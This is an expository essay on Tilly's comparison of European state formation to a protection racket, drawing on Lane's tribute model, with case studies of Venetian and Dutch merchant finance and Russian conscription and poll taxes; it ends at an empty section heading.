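# War making and state making as a protection racket in European state formation

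## Why Tilly compared states to protection rackets

Historians and social scientists who study state formation ask how governments came to control large territories, keep permanent armies and tax the people who live there. Hardly any European ruler did all of this in the year 1000, but most did by the late eighteenth century. One well-known explanation is that war was the main cause. The American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, argued that rulers fought their rivals, forced their subjects to supply the means to fight, and ended up with tax offices, courts and police that none of them had set out to build. He compared this process to a protection racket, in which someone creates a threat and then charges for reducing it.

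Tilly wanted to explain one kind of government, which he called the national state. He defined it as a relatively centralized organization whose officials claim, with more or less success, to control the main concentrated means of violence within the population of a large, continuous territory. France in 1750 fits this definition, unlike a medieval kingdom in which dozens of lords kept their own troops.

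Tilly's essay grew out of his historical work on Western Europe, particularly France after 1600, but he warned readers that it offered few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name." He chose his examples to illustrate the idea, so they cannot also test it. He also said that he did not mean to brand all generals and statesmen as murderers or thieves.

### Telling a racketeer from a protector

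The word "protection" can bring to mind the safety of a sturdy roof or a large insurance policy. It can also bring to mind a local strongman who makes merchants pay to avoid damage that he himself threatens to do. Tilly thought the difference was a matter of degree and depended mainly on whether the danger is real and whether it comes from outside the protector's control. Someone who creates a danger and sells protection from it is a racketeer, while someone who sells needed protection and has little say over whether the danger appears is a legitimate protector (in the moral sense), especially if he charges no more than his competitors. The best offer is reliable, low-priced protection from both local racketeers and outside marauders.

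Whether protection is a racket depends mostly on whether the protector controls the danger. A protector who charges even a small fee for holding back his own men is running a racket, but overcharging for defence against a real outside enemy is not racketeering.

Tilly argued that a government runs a protection racket to the extent that it protects its citizens from threats that are imaginary or that its own activities cause. He thought many governments did this, because they commonly stir up or even invent threats of foreign war, and because their own taxing and repression are often the largest current threat to their citizens' livelihoods. But governments have an authority that racketeers lack. Tilly, following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, attributed this authority largely to the willingness of other power-holders to back them.

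The test is hard to apply to war between princes. When two neighbouring princes both keep armies, the subjects of each face a real danger from across the border that their own prince does not control. Each prince can therefore pass as a legitimate protector, even though the two together produce the danger. If one of them attacks first, his subjects then pay for protection from a reprisal that he provoked. How much a particular ruler resembled a racketeer therefore depends a good deal on who started the fighting, and Tilly did not examine that question war by war.

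### The pictures of the state that Tilly rejected

Tilly compared state makers to racketeers to replace three more flattering accounts of government. He claimed that the description "coercive and self-seeking entrepreneurs" fits the European record of the past few centuries far better than any of them. The first account is the social contract, in which subjects agree to obey a government in return for what it gives them. The second is an open market, in which the operators of armies and states offer their services to willing customers. The third holds that a society's shared norms and expectations give rise to a certain kind of government.

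Tilly compared states to protection rackets mainly because it took so long for anyone to distinguish rulers from bandits. Early in European state formation, many parties used violence routinely, and many of them had a recognized right to do so. Kings commissioned privateers and hired sometime bandits to raid their enemies. They expected soldiers to provide for themselves by preying on civilians, and soldiers dismissed after a war often continued to do so without the king's authorization. Lords who never claimed to be kings also kept armed followers and levied troops. A king needed some of these lords to fight a war, but they were also his likeliest opponents, which is why civil war so reliably broke out when a child held the throne before the seventeenth century.

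This counts against the contract and market models, since nobody in this account waits for a customer's consent. It counts less against shared norms, which might still explain why people accepted one armed claimant and resisted another. Tilly listed "wider assent" from subjects among the things that eventually distinguished state violence from other violence, but in his account that assent comes late, after one party has already beaten the others. He also denied that authority rests only on force, or that protection is all a government provides. Some people may well decide that its other services make living under its monopoly worthwhile.

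### What the protector earns

Tilly took his analysis of the profits of protection from Frederic Lane, an economic historian of Venice. Lane's *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence* (1958) treated governments as enterprises that sell protection whether people want it or not. Lane thought this trade favoured monopoly, because armed bands competing for a village drive up the cost of keeping it safe, whereas competing bakers bring down the price of bread. The area that one ruler could hold most economically changed with warfare. Across much of medieval Europe, Lane wrote, governing more than a province brought disadvantages of scale. By the seventeenth century, a government could hardly keep outsiders from even a single province unless its forces were strong enough to conquer a kingdom.

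Tilly illustrated Lane's model with a numerical example. A prince can hold off foreign enemies and control his subjects for 50 million pounds, but he collects 75 million in taxes for that purpose. One of his merchants pays 10 pounds of those taxes and gets safe access to world markets. Foreign merchants each pay their own princes 15 pounds for the same access.

- Tribute, which is what the protector collects beyond the cost of supplying protection: 75 − 50 = 25 million pounds, to the prince.
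- Protection rent, which is the gain to a merchant who pays less for security than foreign competitors pay: 15 − 10 = 5 pounds, to the merchant.

Tribute and protection rent measure different things, so a subject can be overcharged and still be better off. A third of the prince's revenue is tribute. If the merchant's tax includes the average share, about 3.33 of his 10 pounds buys him nothing, but he still has a 5-pound advantage over his foreign rivals. Lane also allowed for governments that create protection rents by attacking their merchants' competitors. If the prince's navy harasses foreign shipping until foreigners must pay 20 pounds for safety, his merchant's rent doubles to 10 pounds, although protection at home is no better or cheaper. Tilly saw the same arithmetic in labour racketeering, where a shipowner pays a union boss to prevent strikes, the boss collects tribute, and the shipowner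 can sail while competitors are stuck in port.

What a protector does with this position depends, in Lane's model, on who owns the government. If citizens in general own it, its managers should hold down both costs and tribute, which leaves protection rents as large as possible. A single self-interested monarch goes for the largest tribute and does not care about the merchants' rents. Managers who own the government themselves pay themselves high wages, so costs stay high, and they charge a high price on top. Tilly's labels for the three were Jeffersonian democracy, petty despotism and military junta. (Lane's monarch is a relative of the economist Mancur Olson's "stationary bandit", an armed ruler who stays put and so gains by taxing moderately rather than looting.)

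It is impossible to tell who owns a government from the level of taxes alone. If taxes stay at 75, a monarch who cuts costs from 50 to 40 takes 35 in tribute. Managers who instead raise their own pay until costs reach 70 take only 5 in tribute, but they also receive the extra 20 as wages. Subjects pay 75 in both cases, so an investigator would have to trace where the money went after collection to tell the two governments apart.

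Tilly added a dominant class to Lane's list of possible owners of a government. A government subordinate to such a class would be expected to maximize that class's profits from the gap between the price and cost of protection, and to adjust protection rents to suit its economic interests. An independent government would be expected to maximize its managers' wages and its own size, and to be indifferent to protection rents. Tilly liked this distinction because it gave scholars something to look for when they argued over whether a state served a dominant class or itself.

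Tilly was less happy with Lane's word "customer". Lane had anticipated the objection that a forced sale is not a sale. He answered that force is a matter of degree, that people who depend on a single supplier of water are in a similar position, and that taxpayers often had ways out. Serfs ran off to towns where they could hide for a year and a day. Smuggling kept kings from charging as much for salt in border regions as in the middle of the kingdom. Lane reserved the word "plunder" for demands so heavy that the payer could not meet them and go on producing.

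Tilly thought all this constrained a good idea, and one of his complaints was about the arithmetic. Lane deliberately ignored the difference between the cost of producing violence in general and the cost of using it to protect customers. In the worked example, the 50 million covers both defence against foreign enemies and "keeping the subjects in line". Suppose keeping them in line costs 20 million. Defence against outsiders then costs 30 million, and subjects pay 45 million more than that, including the 20 million spent on making sure they pay. The official tribute of 25 million leaves out almost half of this excess. Lane's own examples also suggest that subjects kept prices down by something closer to running away than to shopping around.

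### Four uses of violence, and how they fed each other

To repair Lane's scheme Tilly split organized violence into four activities, of which only protection corresponds to what Lane had analysed.

| Activity | What rulers do | Organization it produced |
|---|---|---|
| War making | Eliminate or neutralize rivals outside their territory | Armies, navies, supporting services |
| State making | Eliminate or neutralize rivals inside it | Lasting means of surveillance and control |
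| Protection | Eliminate or neutralize the enemies of their clients | Courts and assemblies where clients could claim their due |
| Extraction | Acquire the means for the other three | Tax collection and accounting |

"State making" here has a narrower meaning than in everyday use. It means defeating local rivals, while the state as a whole results from all four activities. The activities overlap, so a war against the trading rivals of a country's merchants also protects those merchants. They can also conflict. When a ruler takes one class's side against another, crushing internal rivals leaves the losing class with less protection than it had.

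The core of Tilly's theory is how war making, extraction and state making connect. He illustrated this with an idealized great lord who makes war well enough to dominate a substantial territory. To keep fighting, the lord needs men, arms, food, lodging, transport and money, which he extracts from the population he now controls. His growing army makes this extraction easier. But other lords in the territory have armed followers and live off the same people, so he cannot extract much until he has destroyed, bought off or subdued these rivals, which is state making. The Tudors broke up the great English lords' armed bands and razed their fortresses, and Richelieu, chief minister to Louis XIII, began doing the same in France in the 1620s.

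Collecting regularly from a whole country takes people to assess, record, judge and enforce. So the lord acquires tax agencies, exchequers, courts and police, which bring in money and keep potential rivals down. The army adds war industries, supply offices and, much later, schools. The lord also makes allies of certain classes, who lend to him, supply skills or help keep everyone else obedient, and in return he protects them against their enemies. With more revenue and fewer opponents at home, he can fight a bigger war, and the sequence starts again. In an earlier version of the essay, *Warmaking and Statemaking as Organized Crime* (1982), Tilly drew this as a square with an activity at each corner and lines joining every pair of corners.

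A king who had beaten the local magnates still needed them, because outside a small city-state no monarch could govern by armed force alone or afford enough officials to govern ordinary people directly. Every European government before the French Revolution ruled to some degree through local notables, who might also lead the next revolt. Kings won their loyalty with tax exemptions, honorific offices and claims on the treasury, which made the notables' welfare depend on the survival of the existing order. Governments only gradually put their own officials into the localities, along with police who answered to the centre and were separate from the army.

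France's royal debt grew quickly as its kings borrowed to fight wars. After losing Milan in 1522, Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent to step up his war against the emperor Charles V. By 1595 the royal debt stood at 300 million francs. When Louis XIV died in 1715, it was about 3 billion, or roughly eighteen years of royal revenue. The Crown's failure to pay on its Paris bonds helped push the city's bourgeoisie into opposition during the Fronde, the civil wars of the mid-seventeenth century.

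Tilly insisted that no one set out to create a national state. Rulers fought to check or overcome competitors and to enjoy power within a secure or growing territory. When they needed money, they first tried quick methods, such as conquest, selling off assets or robbing people who had capital. These sources ran out, so over the long run rulers had to arrange regular credit and taxes, and they acquired a lasting interest in their subjects' prosperity. Few of them foresaw that this would produce national states. Competition also helped determine which states survived, since a state that put little effort into war was likely to disappear, and each large war generally ended with fewer national states than had entered it.

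### Why some states came out bulkier than others

If the apparatus of the state is a by-product, its size should depend on the work that produced it. Tilly argued that, other things being equal, the more costly the activity, the more organization it left behind. Cost here is relative to the resources available to the ruler. Prussia, which built an army to match those of much larger neighbours, ended up with an immense bureaucracy, while England could tax its rich commercial economy with a fairly small one.

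The same reasoning applies to each activity. Taxes on land cost more to collect than taxes on trade, especially trade that passes an easily watched checkpoint. Denmark controlled the entrance to the Baltic and could profit from customs as few other states could. Territories full of great landlords or divided by religion were expensive to subdue. Spain's swollen court and judiciary grew out of centuries of effort to subdue internal enemies, whereas Sweden managed with a small and effective apparatus. Protection became more expensive with distance, and Portugal built a massive structure in its failed attempt to shut its merchants' competitors out of the spice trade.

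So a large bureaucracy is poor evidence of a strong state. It may only mean that the ruler was fighting beyond his means, or had to collect taxes from people with little cash. The rule is also hard to test, because it assumes "other things being equal" and the handful of countries used as examples differed in nearly everything. Tilly also gave no measurements of cost or bulk.

### Coercion and capital

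Tilly thought Lane had understated how much military expansion depended on accumulated wealth, and in his 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, he rebuilt the theory around that dependence. He asked why Europe had produced such different kinds of states over a thousand years, and why they ended up as versions of the same kind. He answered with two variables, coercion and capital. He used "coercion" to mean concentrated means of force, and "capital" to mean concentrated wealth that someone can lend, tax or spend on force.

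Different mixtures of capital and coercion put rulers on different paths. Where wealth was scarce, as in Russia, rulers followed the coercion-intensive path and took men, food and labour directly. On the capital-intensive path, as in Venice and the Dutch Republic, they rented or borrowed force through merchants who kept political control. Capitalized coercion lay between these, with a territorial ruler who brought lenders and taxpayers into the structure of the state, as in Britain. Stuurman stressed in *A Millennium of European State Formation*, a review essay on Tilly's book, that states of this mixed kind used cities and capital productively instead of simply extracting wealth from them, and eventually prevailed.

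Readers often overlook the second variable, capital. The bellicist theory holds that war and preparation for war were the main causes of the modern state, and scholars usually cite Tilly for it, quoting his line that war made the state and the state made war. A political scientist writing on the blog Duck of Minerva (2013) complained that people reduce this to "more war, more state", which is a plausible reading of the early work but not of the 1990 book. The complaint seems right, because the effect of a war depends on both coercion and capital. The same war can leave one country with a serf army and another with a bond market, and this difference can't be predicted from the number of wars alone.

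Another scholar, who works on late medieval city-leagues, replied on Duck of Minerva that a deeper problem remained, because Tilly had overestimated how much coercive power early modern rulers had. That would damage the theory more than a misreading does. If kings were too weak to take much by force, most of their revenue must have come from bargains, and the comparison to racketeers would be weaker. Tilly's theory did include bargaining, but as a result of coercion and the resistance to it.

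### What resistance bought

In a paragraph added to the 1985 version of the essay, Tilly argued that when ordinary people vigorously resisted war making and state making, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions, and courts of appeal. These concessions limited how rulers could later wage war and collect taxes. Resistance had far more effect when part of the ruling class joined in. The gentry's mobilization against Charles I changed English institutions in a way that none of the many Tudor rebellions had.

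Tilly developed the claim more fully in *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995). From about 1750, armies and navies grew so large that rulers turned from mercenaries to their own populations for soldiers and for the taxes to pay them. People resisted conscription, taxes and seizures in ways that ranged from foot-dragging to rebellion. Rulers responded with repression, persuasion and bargaining. The bargains produced citizenship, by which Tilly meant mutually enforceable rights and obligations between a state and everyone in a defined category of people. The build-up also weakened the generals politically. Troops drawn from the home population could less easily live by robbing it, so governments had to house and supply them separately. That required civilian offices and money voted by legislatures, both of which limited the army's power.

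Tilly's French material shows a rough link between military service and political rights. In 1792 the revolutionaries extended the vote to wage-earners without property, largely because they believed that men liable to fight for a government should help choose it. The next spring the government demanded a large levy of troops, and much of the west and south resisted. At Seysses, a village near Toulouse, an armed crowd shouted that people should kill the "patriots", the regime's supporters, because the government was exposing citizens to the risk of death. The authorities sent at least two hundred National Guards to search for weapons and make arrests, and made the villagers pay for the operation.

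So resistance does not always win concessions, or win them for the people who resist. In Seysses it brought soldiers and a bill. Tilly's claim is about concessions that accumulated over generations, so it is hard to refute or prove with a single case, whether a village or a constitution. It is easier to test where he named conditions. Tilly proposed that rulers must consult citizens when they depend on extensive domestic taxes, and that revenue drawn directly from exports does not have this effect. He thought broad citizenship required large-scale recruitment from the domestic population, domestic taxes, and alliances across classes.

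The bargain fails when a ruler can get money, weapons and soldiers without the population's help, because the ruler then has little reason to make concessions. In 1985, Tilly applied this reasoning to countries that got their armies from a foreign patron. European rulers had built their forces through long struggles with their own subjects, which left the rulers vulnerable to courts, assemblies and creditors who could refuse to lend. The newer armies had developed without such struggles. Tilly wrote that they easily overshadowed every other organization in the country and gave whoever commanded them a strong incentive to seize the state.

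## Venice and the Dutch Republic: protection run by merchants

Venice and the Dutch Republic followed the capital-intensive path, on which many of the people who paid for the fleets and armies also decided where to send them. Tilly wrote that where protection outweighed the other uses of violence, as it did in these two states, "oligarchies of the protected classes" tended to dominate politics. In Lane's model, owners who are also customers keep tribute low and protection rents high. Both states had such owners, though many people who paid for protection had no share in the ownership.

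### What Venetian traders gained from their navy

Venice stood in a lagoon with little farmland and lived by shipping. Its naval policy consistently aimed to protect, enhance or extend the city's trade, according to *Foundations of Venetian Naval Strategy*. The gain is easiest to measure in the Byzantine Empire, where the emperor Alexios I freed Venetian merchants from all commercial dues in the late eleventh century. The most important was a ten percent customs and sales duty (Jacoby 1994). On goods worth 1,000 gold coins, a merchant who paid the full duty owed 100 and a Venetian owed nothing. The Venetian's protection rent was therefore up to 100 coins, less whatever extra he paid at home for the fleet.

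In the usual account, which the reference publisher EBSCO follows, Alexios made the grant in 1082 because Venice had sent ships to help him fight the Normans. *Byzantine trade privileges to Venice in the eleventh century* argues for 1092 instead. The later date would make the exemption look less like a direct payment for the ships.

Alexios's son, John II, refused to renew Venice's exemption, and Venetian fleets raided Byzantine islands in the 1120s until he gave way. The Venetians had defended Alexios against an outside enemy, but John was paying them to stop their own attacks, which is a protection racket. In 1204 they helped a crusading army capture Constantinople.

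Venetians carried their most valuable cargoes, such as silk, spices and bullion, in galleys, which were fast enough to escape pirates and could stay together in convoy. Galleys were also excellent warships, and each needed a crew of more than 150. In the 1320s the city took over the galley trade from private owners. It built and owned the ships, chose their destinations and sailing dates, and auctioned each one to an operator for a single voyage. Puga and Trefler (2014) give some prices in *International Trade and Institutional Change*. The average winning bid between 1332 and 1345 was 793 ducats, each containing about 3.6 grams of gold. By the late fifteenth century the full cost of chartering a galley had reached 9,200 ducats, excluding wages and food for five to eleven months. Early in that century a galley's cargo was often worth more than 150,000 ducats.

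A ruler who wanted the largest possible tribute would have charged more than this. Even the late charter cost was only about 6 percent of the value of such a cargo. But an auction should push the price towards what the voyage is worth to the bidders, so low bids may also mean that few people were competing. Only nobles could bid, which suggests that limited competition was part of the reason.

### How the owners shut the door

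Venice's nobility became closed between 1297 and 1323, when the leading families made membership of the Great Council, the city's parliament, hereditary through a series of reforms known as the Serrata, or "closure". They also admitted many newer families who might have threatened the arrangement if excluded. The enlarged nobility then restricted trade. The nobles reserved the galleys for themselves and, in 1324, passed a law that forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth. The law kept poorer merchants out of the most profitable routes whenever the city enforced it.

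To measure the effect, Puga and Trefler searched 2,833 surviving commercial documents and found 381 examples of the colleganza. In this contract, an investor who stayed at home financed a travelling merchant, who kept a share of the profit, so a man with no capital could enter long-distance trade. They counted merchants as commoners if their families had no members in the Great Council between 1261 and 1323. Commoners took part in 51 percent of the contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27 percent of those from 1310 to 1323, and one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342.

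The same drop appears in the contracts of a single notary who worked throughout the change. Commoners appear in 7 of his 44 contracts before 1324 and in 1 of 34 afterwards. Looking at one notary avoids the false drop that could arise if different notaries served different customers. Commoners still traded in bulk goods on less profitable routes.

Ownership also continued to concentrate among the nobles. Between 1495 and 1529, thirty people from seventeen families held 38 percent of the shares in the galleys. In 1506 the merchant Michiel da Lezze told his son, who was operating a galley, to agree with the other operators to hold down the price of wool in Valencia. After the voyage the operators agreed again, this time to raise the price in Venice.

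Lane's prediction therefore holds for Venetian nobles, who got cheap protection and large rents. Other Venetians paid for this in ways that tax figures don't include. When the galley operators raised the price of wool, for example, a Venetian weaver paid something very like tribute through the higher price. Venice's government was closer to one owned by a dominant class, the type Tilly added to Lane's list, than to one owned by citizens in general.

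### How the Dutch paid for a navy

The Dutch Republic began as a group of provinces in revolt against Philip II of Spain, and apart from one long truce it fought Spain until 1648. The rebels taxed trade to fund the fighting at sea. From 1572 in Zeeland and 1573 in Holland, merchants had to buy a licence to trade with the enemy. They also paid convoy money for an escort on dangerous routes. Privateering, the authorized capture of enemy ships, brought in almost 150,000 guilders a year in the mid-1570s, nearly as much as the licences. From 1586 officials collected the convoy and licence duties separately from provincial taxes, and the money went to the admiralties, the regional boards that ran the navy.

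Merchants paid convoy money for protection against enemies whom the rebels did not control. Licence money was closer to a racket, since merchants paid the rebels to let through cargo that the rebels would otherwise have stopped. Both duties raised less than they could have, because merchants evaded them and collectors applied the rates unevenly. The admiralties also could not rely on the extra money that the provinces promised them. Holland alone owed 58 percent under a quota introduced in 1634.

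### Holland's taxes and loans

Holland, the richest province, paid for much of the war on land. Eighteen cities had votes in its assembly, the Estates of Holland. In 1574 the Estates took over the cities' excises (taxes on consumer goods) and made them uniform across the province. They also borrowed, mostly from Holland's own inhabitants, through tax receivers in each of the eighteen cities. The receivers sold annuities, which paid interest for a lifetime or until the province chose to repay, and short-term bills, which the holder could cash in within a year.

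Gelderblom and Jonker (2011), in *Public Finance and Economic Growth*, reconstructed the debt from the Estates' resolutions and accounts. In 1590 the province paid 12 percent on new loans. The rate fell to 8.3 percent in 1597, 6.25 in 1608, 5 in the 1640s and 4 in 1655. One guilder of yearly tax revenue could pay the interest on about 8 guilders of debt at 12 percent, but on 25 guilders at 4 percent. The share of revenue spent on interest is roughly the interest rate multiplied by the ratio of debt to yearly revenue, as the last column shows.

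| Year | Holland's debt (million guilders) | Interest rate | Debt in years of revenue | Share of revenue spent on interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1609 | 14.4 | 6.25% | about 3 | about 19% |
| 1648 | 125.5 | 5% | about 12 | about 60% |
| 1690 | 160 | 4% | 8.5 | about 34% |
| 1713 | almost 300 | 4% | over 14 | about 56% |

The last two shares are too high, because by then the province was taxing the interest on older loans. In 1648 interest was 7 million guilders a year, which implies a revenue of nearly 12 million. Holland had roughly 800,000 inhabitants, so the revenue was about 15 guilders a head. The debt was nearly 160 guilders a head, when average wealth was about 650.

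Gelderblom and Jonker think interest rates could fall only when lenders both trusted Holland and had money to spare. Lenders had reason to trust the province, since they and the politicians were often the same people. Yet between 1599 and 1603, when trade offered much better returns, Holland had to force wealthy households to lend about half of what it raised, even though it was paying its debts. Receivers even threatened to stop the interest on existing loans if investors refused their share of the new ones. After 1650 the economy slowed, savings built up for lack of better investments, and rates fell although Holland had made no great constitutional change.

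Holland's debt could grow so fast because its creditors were in effect lending their interest back. Between 1621 and 1648 the debt rose by about as much as the province paid out in interest. The system was vulnerable because holders of bills could all ask for their money at once, as they did in 1672 when England, France and two German princes attacked the Republic. The Estates suspended repayments on 13 June, and bills fell to 30 percent of their face value. Over the next three years the province raised 10 million guilders in voluntary loans and nearly 25 million in forced ones.

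### Fighting larger monarchies with few officials

Around 1700 the Dutch Republic had about 2 million people and kept roughly 100,000 men under arms. France had ten times the population and about four times as many soldiers. The Dutch hired many of their troops abroad, so the size of their army depended more on money than on the number of Dutchmen available to serve.

Holland also fitted Tilly's rule that a small apparatus can tax a rich commercial economy heavily, since people who buy beer and bread in town markets are easier to tax than peasants who eat what they grow. Stuurman notes that the political scientist Thomas Ertman disputes this, arguing that highly commercial economies go with larger and more sophisticated tax organizations. The disagreement may depend partly on which officials one counts. A count of officials in The Hague would miss most of Holland's city receivers, who did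 much of the work that royal officials did elsewhere. They sold the loans, paid the interest and judged what local investors would accept.

Local control also made lenders easier to reach, because a receiver knew who in his city had savings. During the wars against Louis XIV the Estates published no financial information, so only the receivers knew how much the province still needed. They could play investors against one another, probably by offering favoured customers better terms.

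### The East India Company

States taxed merchants and borrowed from them. Gelderblom's *The Organization of Long-Distance Trade in England and the Dutch Republic, 1550–1650* also describes merchants as instruments of policy who served as privateers and supplied ships. The Dutch East India Company took this role furthest. Its 1602 charter gave it a monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and the right to build forts, sign treaties and wage war there.

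In 1621 the Company conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg, because the islanders kept selling to its competitors. Its forces killed, enslaved or drove out most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants, and the Company brought in enslaved people to work the nutmeg groves. In Tilly's terms, this was war making on behalf of clients, in this case the Company's shareholders in Amsterdam. Merchant control at home did nothing to limit force abroad, because the Bandanese who suffered it had no say in the Company or the Republic.

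The Company also provided the state with military force. When the Dutch fought the English off Lowestoft in June 1665, four of the six ships in the Dutch fleet with more than 70 guns belonged to the Company. In return for its help, the Company was to have its charter extended to the end of 1700. The previous renewal, in the 1640s, had been heavily contested.

### Did the Dutch owners keep tribute low?

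Many of the men who governed Holland also held its debt, so they could have paid themselves more than the market rate of interest, which would have amounted to tribute. Comparing interest rates offers a rough check. Around 1660 the province paid 4 percent, while the trustees of Amsterdam's orphans lent privately at 3.5 to 4 percent and the city's leading merchants could borrow at 3 to 3.5. If the province overpaid by half a point on about 130 million guilders of debt, the cost was 650,000 guilders a year. That was between 5 and 6 percent of its revenue, compared with a third of the prince's revenue in Tilly's worked example of tribute. Part of the half point may have compensated creditors for the risk of lending to a government often at war.

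By this measure Lane was right about Holland. The owners also sometimes imposed losses on themselves. In 1652 the statesman Johan de Witt proposed an interest cut, which caused such an uproar that the Estates shelved it, but they carried one through three years later.

The measure does not show who paid. Lane's scheme treats interest as a cost of protection, yet the 7 million guilders passed from everyone who bought taxed goods to households with savings. A labourer who owned no annuities paid excise on his beer, and some of that tax went to his employer as interest. Small, closed groups of wealthy families ran the cities that voted in the Estates. Most villagers had no direct voice there, and the Republic taxed the southern territories it had conquered from Spain without giving them a vote. After the crisis of 1672, the Estates let large investors set one wealth tax off against another.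 This did not help people who lived on a single annuity and were too poor to owe the second tax.

### Cooperation or coercion?

In a reply on Duck of Minerva, Michael Martoccio, a historian of city-leagues, argued that Tilly had overrated rulers' coercive power and that rulers' main problem was cooperation. Until the late seventeenth century, he wrote, independent companies and military contractors supplied force more efficiently than governments did. Rulers therefore had to find partners, share costs with them and hold hired commanders to their contracts. Cities and princes did this through detailed written pacts, which they usually kept.

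Much of Holland's history supports Martoccio. In 1623, when the Estates were considering a voluntary loan, Delft objected that its investors would want a higher rate and suggested a wealth tax or a forced loan instead. The cities argued over the same choice for years, and nothing in these debates resembles Tilly's great lord crushing his neighbours. A reader replied to Martoccio that Tilly's capital-intensive path already involves this kind of coordination, at least in raising revenue. The objection is fair, although Tilly said little about how the contracts worked.

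Cooperation explains how the owners reached decisions better than it explains what they decided. The cities agreed among themselves to take forced loans from their own wealthy residents and to tax everyone's food and drink. Venetian nobles cooperated to keep commoners off the galleys. Martoccio's point weakens the comparison with racketeers for the owners' dealings with one another, but much less for their treatment of people who paid excises, and hardly at all for their treatment of the Bandanese.

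Neither side of this argument explains why merchants came to power. Stuurman thinks Tilly's stress on war and money misses an important part of the Dutch case, Philip II's attempt to impose a single religion. This attempt united religious opponents with people who resented his taxes, and he lost control of both.

### Why larger states overtook them

Tilly's answer, as Stuurman summarizes it, is that city-states had capital and efficient government but too few people. As armies grew, a state with 2 million inhabitants had to spend far more per head than one with 20 million to field a comparable force. The Dutch could do this as long as they borrowed much more cheaply than their enemies. But once their interest rate had fallen from 12 percent to 4, another drop of that size was impossible. After 1690 the debt almost doubled, and the Estates had to offer tax exemptions and even lottery prizes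 to sell new loans. By then, Holland's cities had stopped supporting offensive wars and wanted to keep out of them.

Venice's decline is harder to attribute to size alone. Puga and Trefler's evidence suggests that the nobles also damaged the open commercial society that had made the city rich. This damage did not quickly destroy the republic, which survived for more than 450 years after the Serrata, until Napoleon ended it in 1797. French troops had helped to overthrow the Dutch Republic two years earlier.

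Once interest rates at home were low, Dutch investors looked abroad, and from the late 1650s foreign monarchs came to Holland to borrow. In the eighteenth century investors in Amsterdam lent to the rulers of Denmark, Austria and Russia. A large monarchy could now get some of the benefits of merchant capital without giving merchants control of the government.

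## Russia and Prussia: armies raised from poor farmland

Russia had few large towns, little coin and no class of wealthy lenders, so its tsars could not borrow from their own subjects as the Estates of Holland did. They followed the coercion-intensive path and depended on landlords to make the peasants support an army. The rulers of Brandenburg-Prussia, a group of scattered territories across the north German plain, also started with poor soil and few people, and they too relied on landlords to control the villages.

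Russian peasants grew little grain that the state could take. In *Army, tax reforms, and well-being in eighteenth-century Russia*, Mustafin collected harvest records from monastery estates in central Russia. In five-year averages between 1701 and 1760, peasants there harvested 1.7 to 3.3 grains of rye for every grain they sowed. They had to keep one grain back as seed, so a yield of 2.6 left 1.6 to eat, sell or hand over. In the famine years of 1731 to 1735 the yield was 1.7, which left 0.7. A harvest about a third smaller therefore left less than half as much food, so demands that a village could meet in a better year could starve it after a poor harvest.

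### Land and serfs in return for service

In the late fifteenth century the rulers of Moscow began to grant cavalrymen land in return for service. A cavalryman held his estate, called a pomest'e, for as long as he served, and the peasants who lived there supported him. Stanziani's *Bondage* describes the "obedience charters" that rulers issued to the peasants on these estates.

This saved the ruler cash, but it worked only if the peasants stayed. Land was plentiful, and a monastery or a great lord could tempt them away with easier terms. A cavalryman with half a dozen peasant households could hardly equip himself for war once two or three had left. Provincial cavalrymen petitioned for help, and over 150 years the government helped them by restricting peasants' right to leave. The law code of 1497 allowed peasants to move only in the two weeks around St George's Day in November. From the 1580s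 the government suspended even that right in certain years, and in 1649 it abolished the time limit for reclaiming a runaway.

Stanziani argues that limits on peasants' movement affected relations between the state and different groups of landowners, and were not a goal in themselves. On this reading, the tsar was protecting small landholders, such as the cavalrymen, from larger ones who poached their labour. In Tilly's terms, the cavalrymen were the tsar's clients, and he protected their hold on the peasants.

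### Peter's recruits and the poll tax

Peter the Great needed a permanent army for his war with Sweden (1700-1721). From 1699 his government levied recruits, mostly peasants, who served for life. Pintner (1978), in *Russia as a Great Power, 1709-1856*, puts the army at 56,000 in 1700 and 204,000 in 1725. By Mustafin's figures, the government took about 328,500 recruits between 1701 and 1725, more than twice the number by which the army grew. The difference of some 180,000 is a rough guide to how many soldiers died, deserted or left, though some recruits went to the navy.

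Peter paid for this army with a head tax. Russia had previously taxed households, and people responded by merging households. Statmuseum's *Peter's reforms and population statistics* reports that the census of 1710 found 19.5 percent fewer homesteads than in 1678. So from 1719 officials counted every male "soul" in the taxed classes, including babies and old men. They divided the army's yearly cost, about 4 million rubles, by 5.4 million souls and set the tax at 74 kopecks (0.74 rubles) each. Peasants without a private landlord paid another 40 kopecks in place of a landlord's dues. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, in 1724 the government authorized regiments quartered around the country to collect the tax and spend it on their own upkeep.

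Besides the poll tax, peasant communities paid emergency fees to supply recruits, often equal to half the poll tax, and the state's salt monopoly had roughly doubled the price of salt. Peter's government had no figure for the total burden. Mustafin (2019), in *The Tax Burden in the Petrine Era*, found that a tax commission first calculated it at the end of 1729.

Pintner thought that villages could spare the men more easily than they could feed them. In a typical five-year period, a village with 100 males lost between one and three, and the loss exceeded five only during the Napoleonic invasion. But a soldier no longer grew his own food. In the late eighteenth century he cost about 50 rubles a year, while a male peasant paid 1 ruble in poll tax and about 0.6 in tax on vodka, so it took the payments of about 31 peasants (50 ÷ 1.6) to keep one soldier. Conscription was a catastrophe for the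 recruit, who was almost certainly illiterate and whose family usually never heard from him again.

Tilly noted that taxes raised for a war rarely fell back afterwards, partly because governments had to pay interest on what they had borrowed. Mustafin found the opposite in Russia, where rulers cut the poll tax several times in peacetime. He points out that Russia took no foreign loans before 1769, so it had no foreign creditors to pay. If he is right, the scarcity of capital helped Russian peasants slightly by making it easier for rulers to lower their taxes.

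The price of salt supports him less clearly. The government raised it from 35 to 50 kopecks a pood (about 16 kilograms) in 1756, as military spending rose, then cut it to 40 in 1762 and back to 35 in 1775.

It is also unclear how much this impoverished the country. The historian Boris Mironov, using recruits' heights as a measure of living standards, found that men born in 1726–1730 were over 3 centimetres shorter than those born in 1701–1705. Yet Broadberry and Korchmina's *Russian Economic Growth during the Eighteenth Century* (2021) estimates that output per head rose between the 1690s and the 1760s. Both could be true if landlords and the state took the gain. But the height data are open to doubt, because villages could buy substitutes and bribe doctors to pass men who were too short.

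### The bargain of 1653

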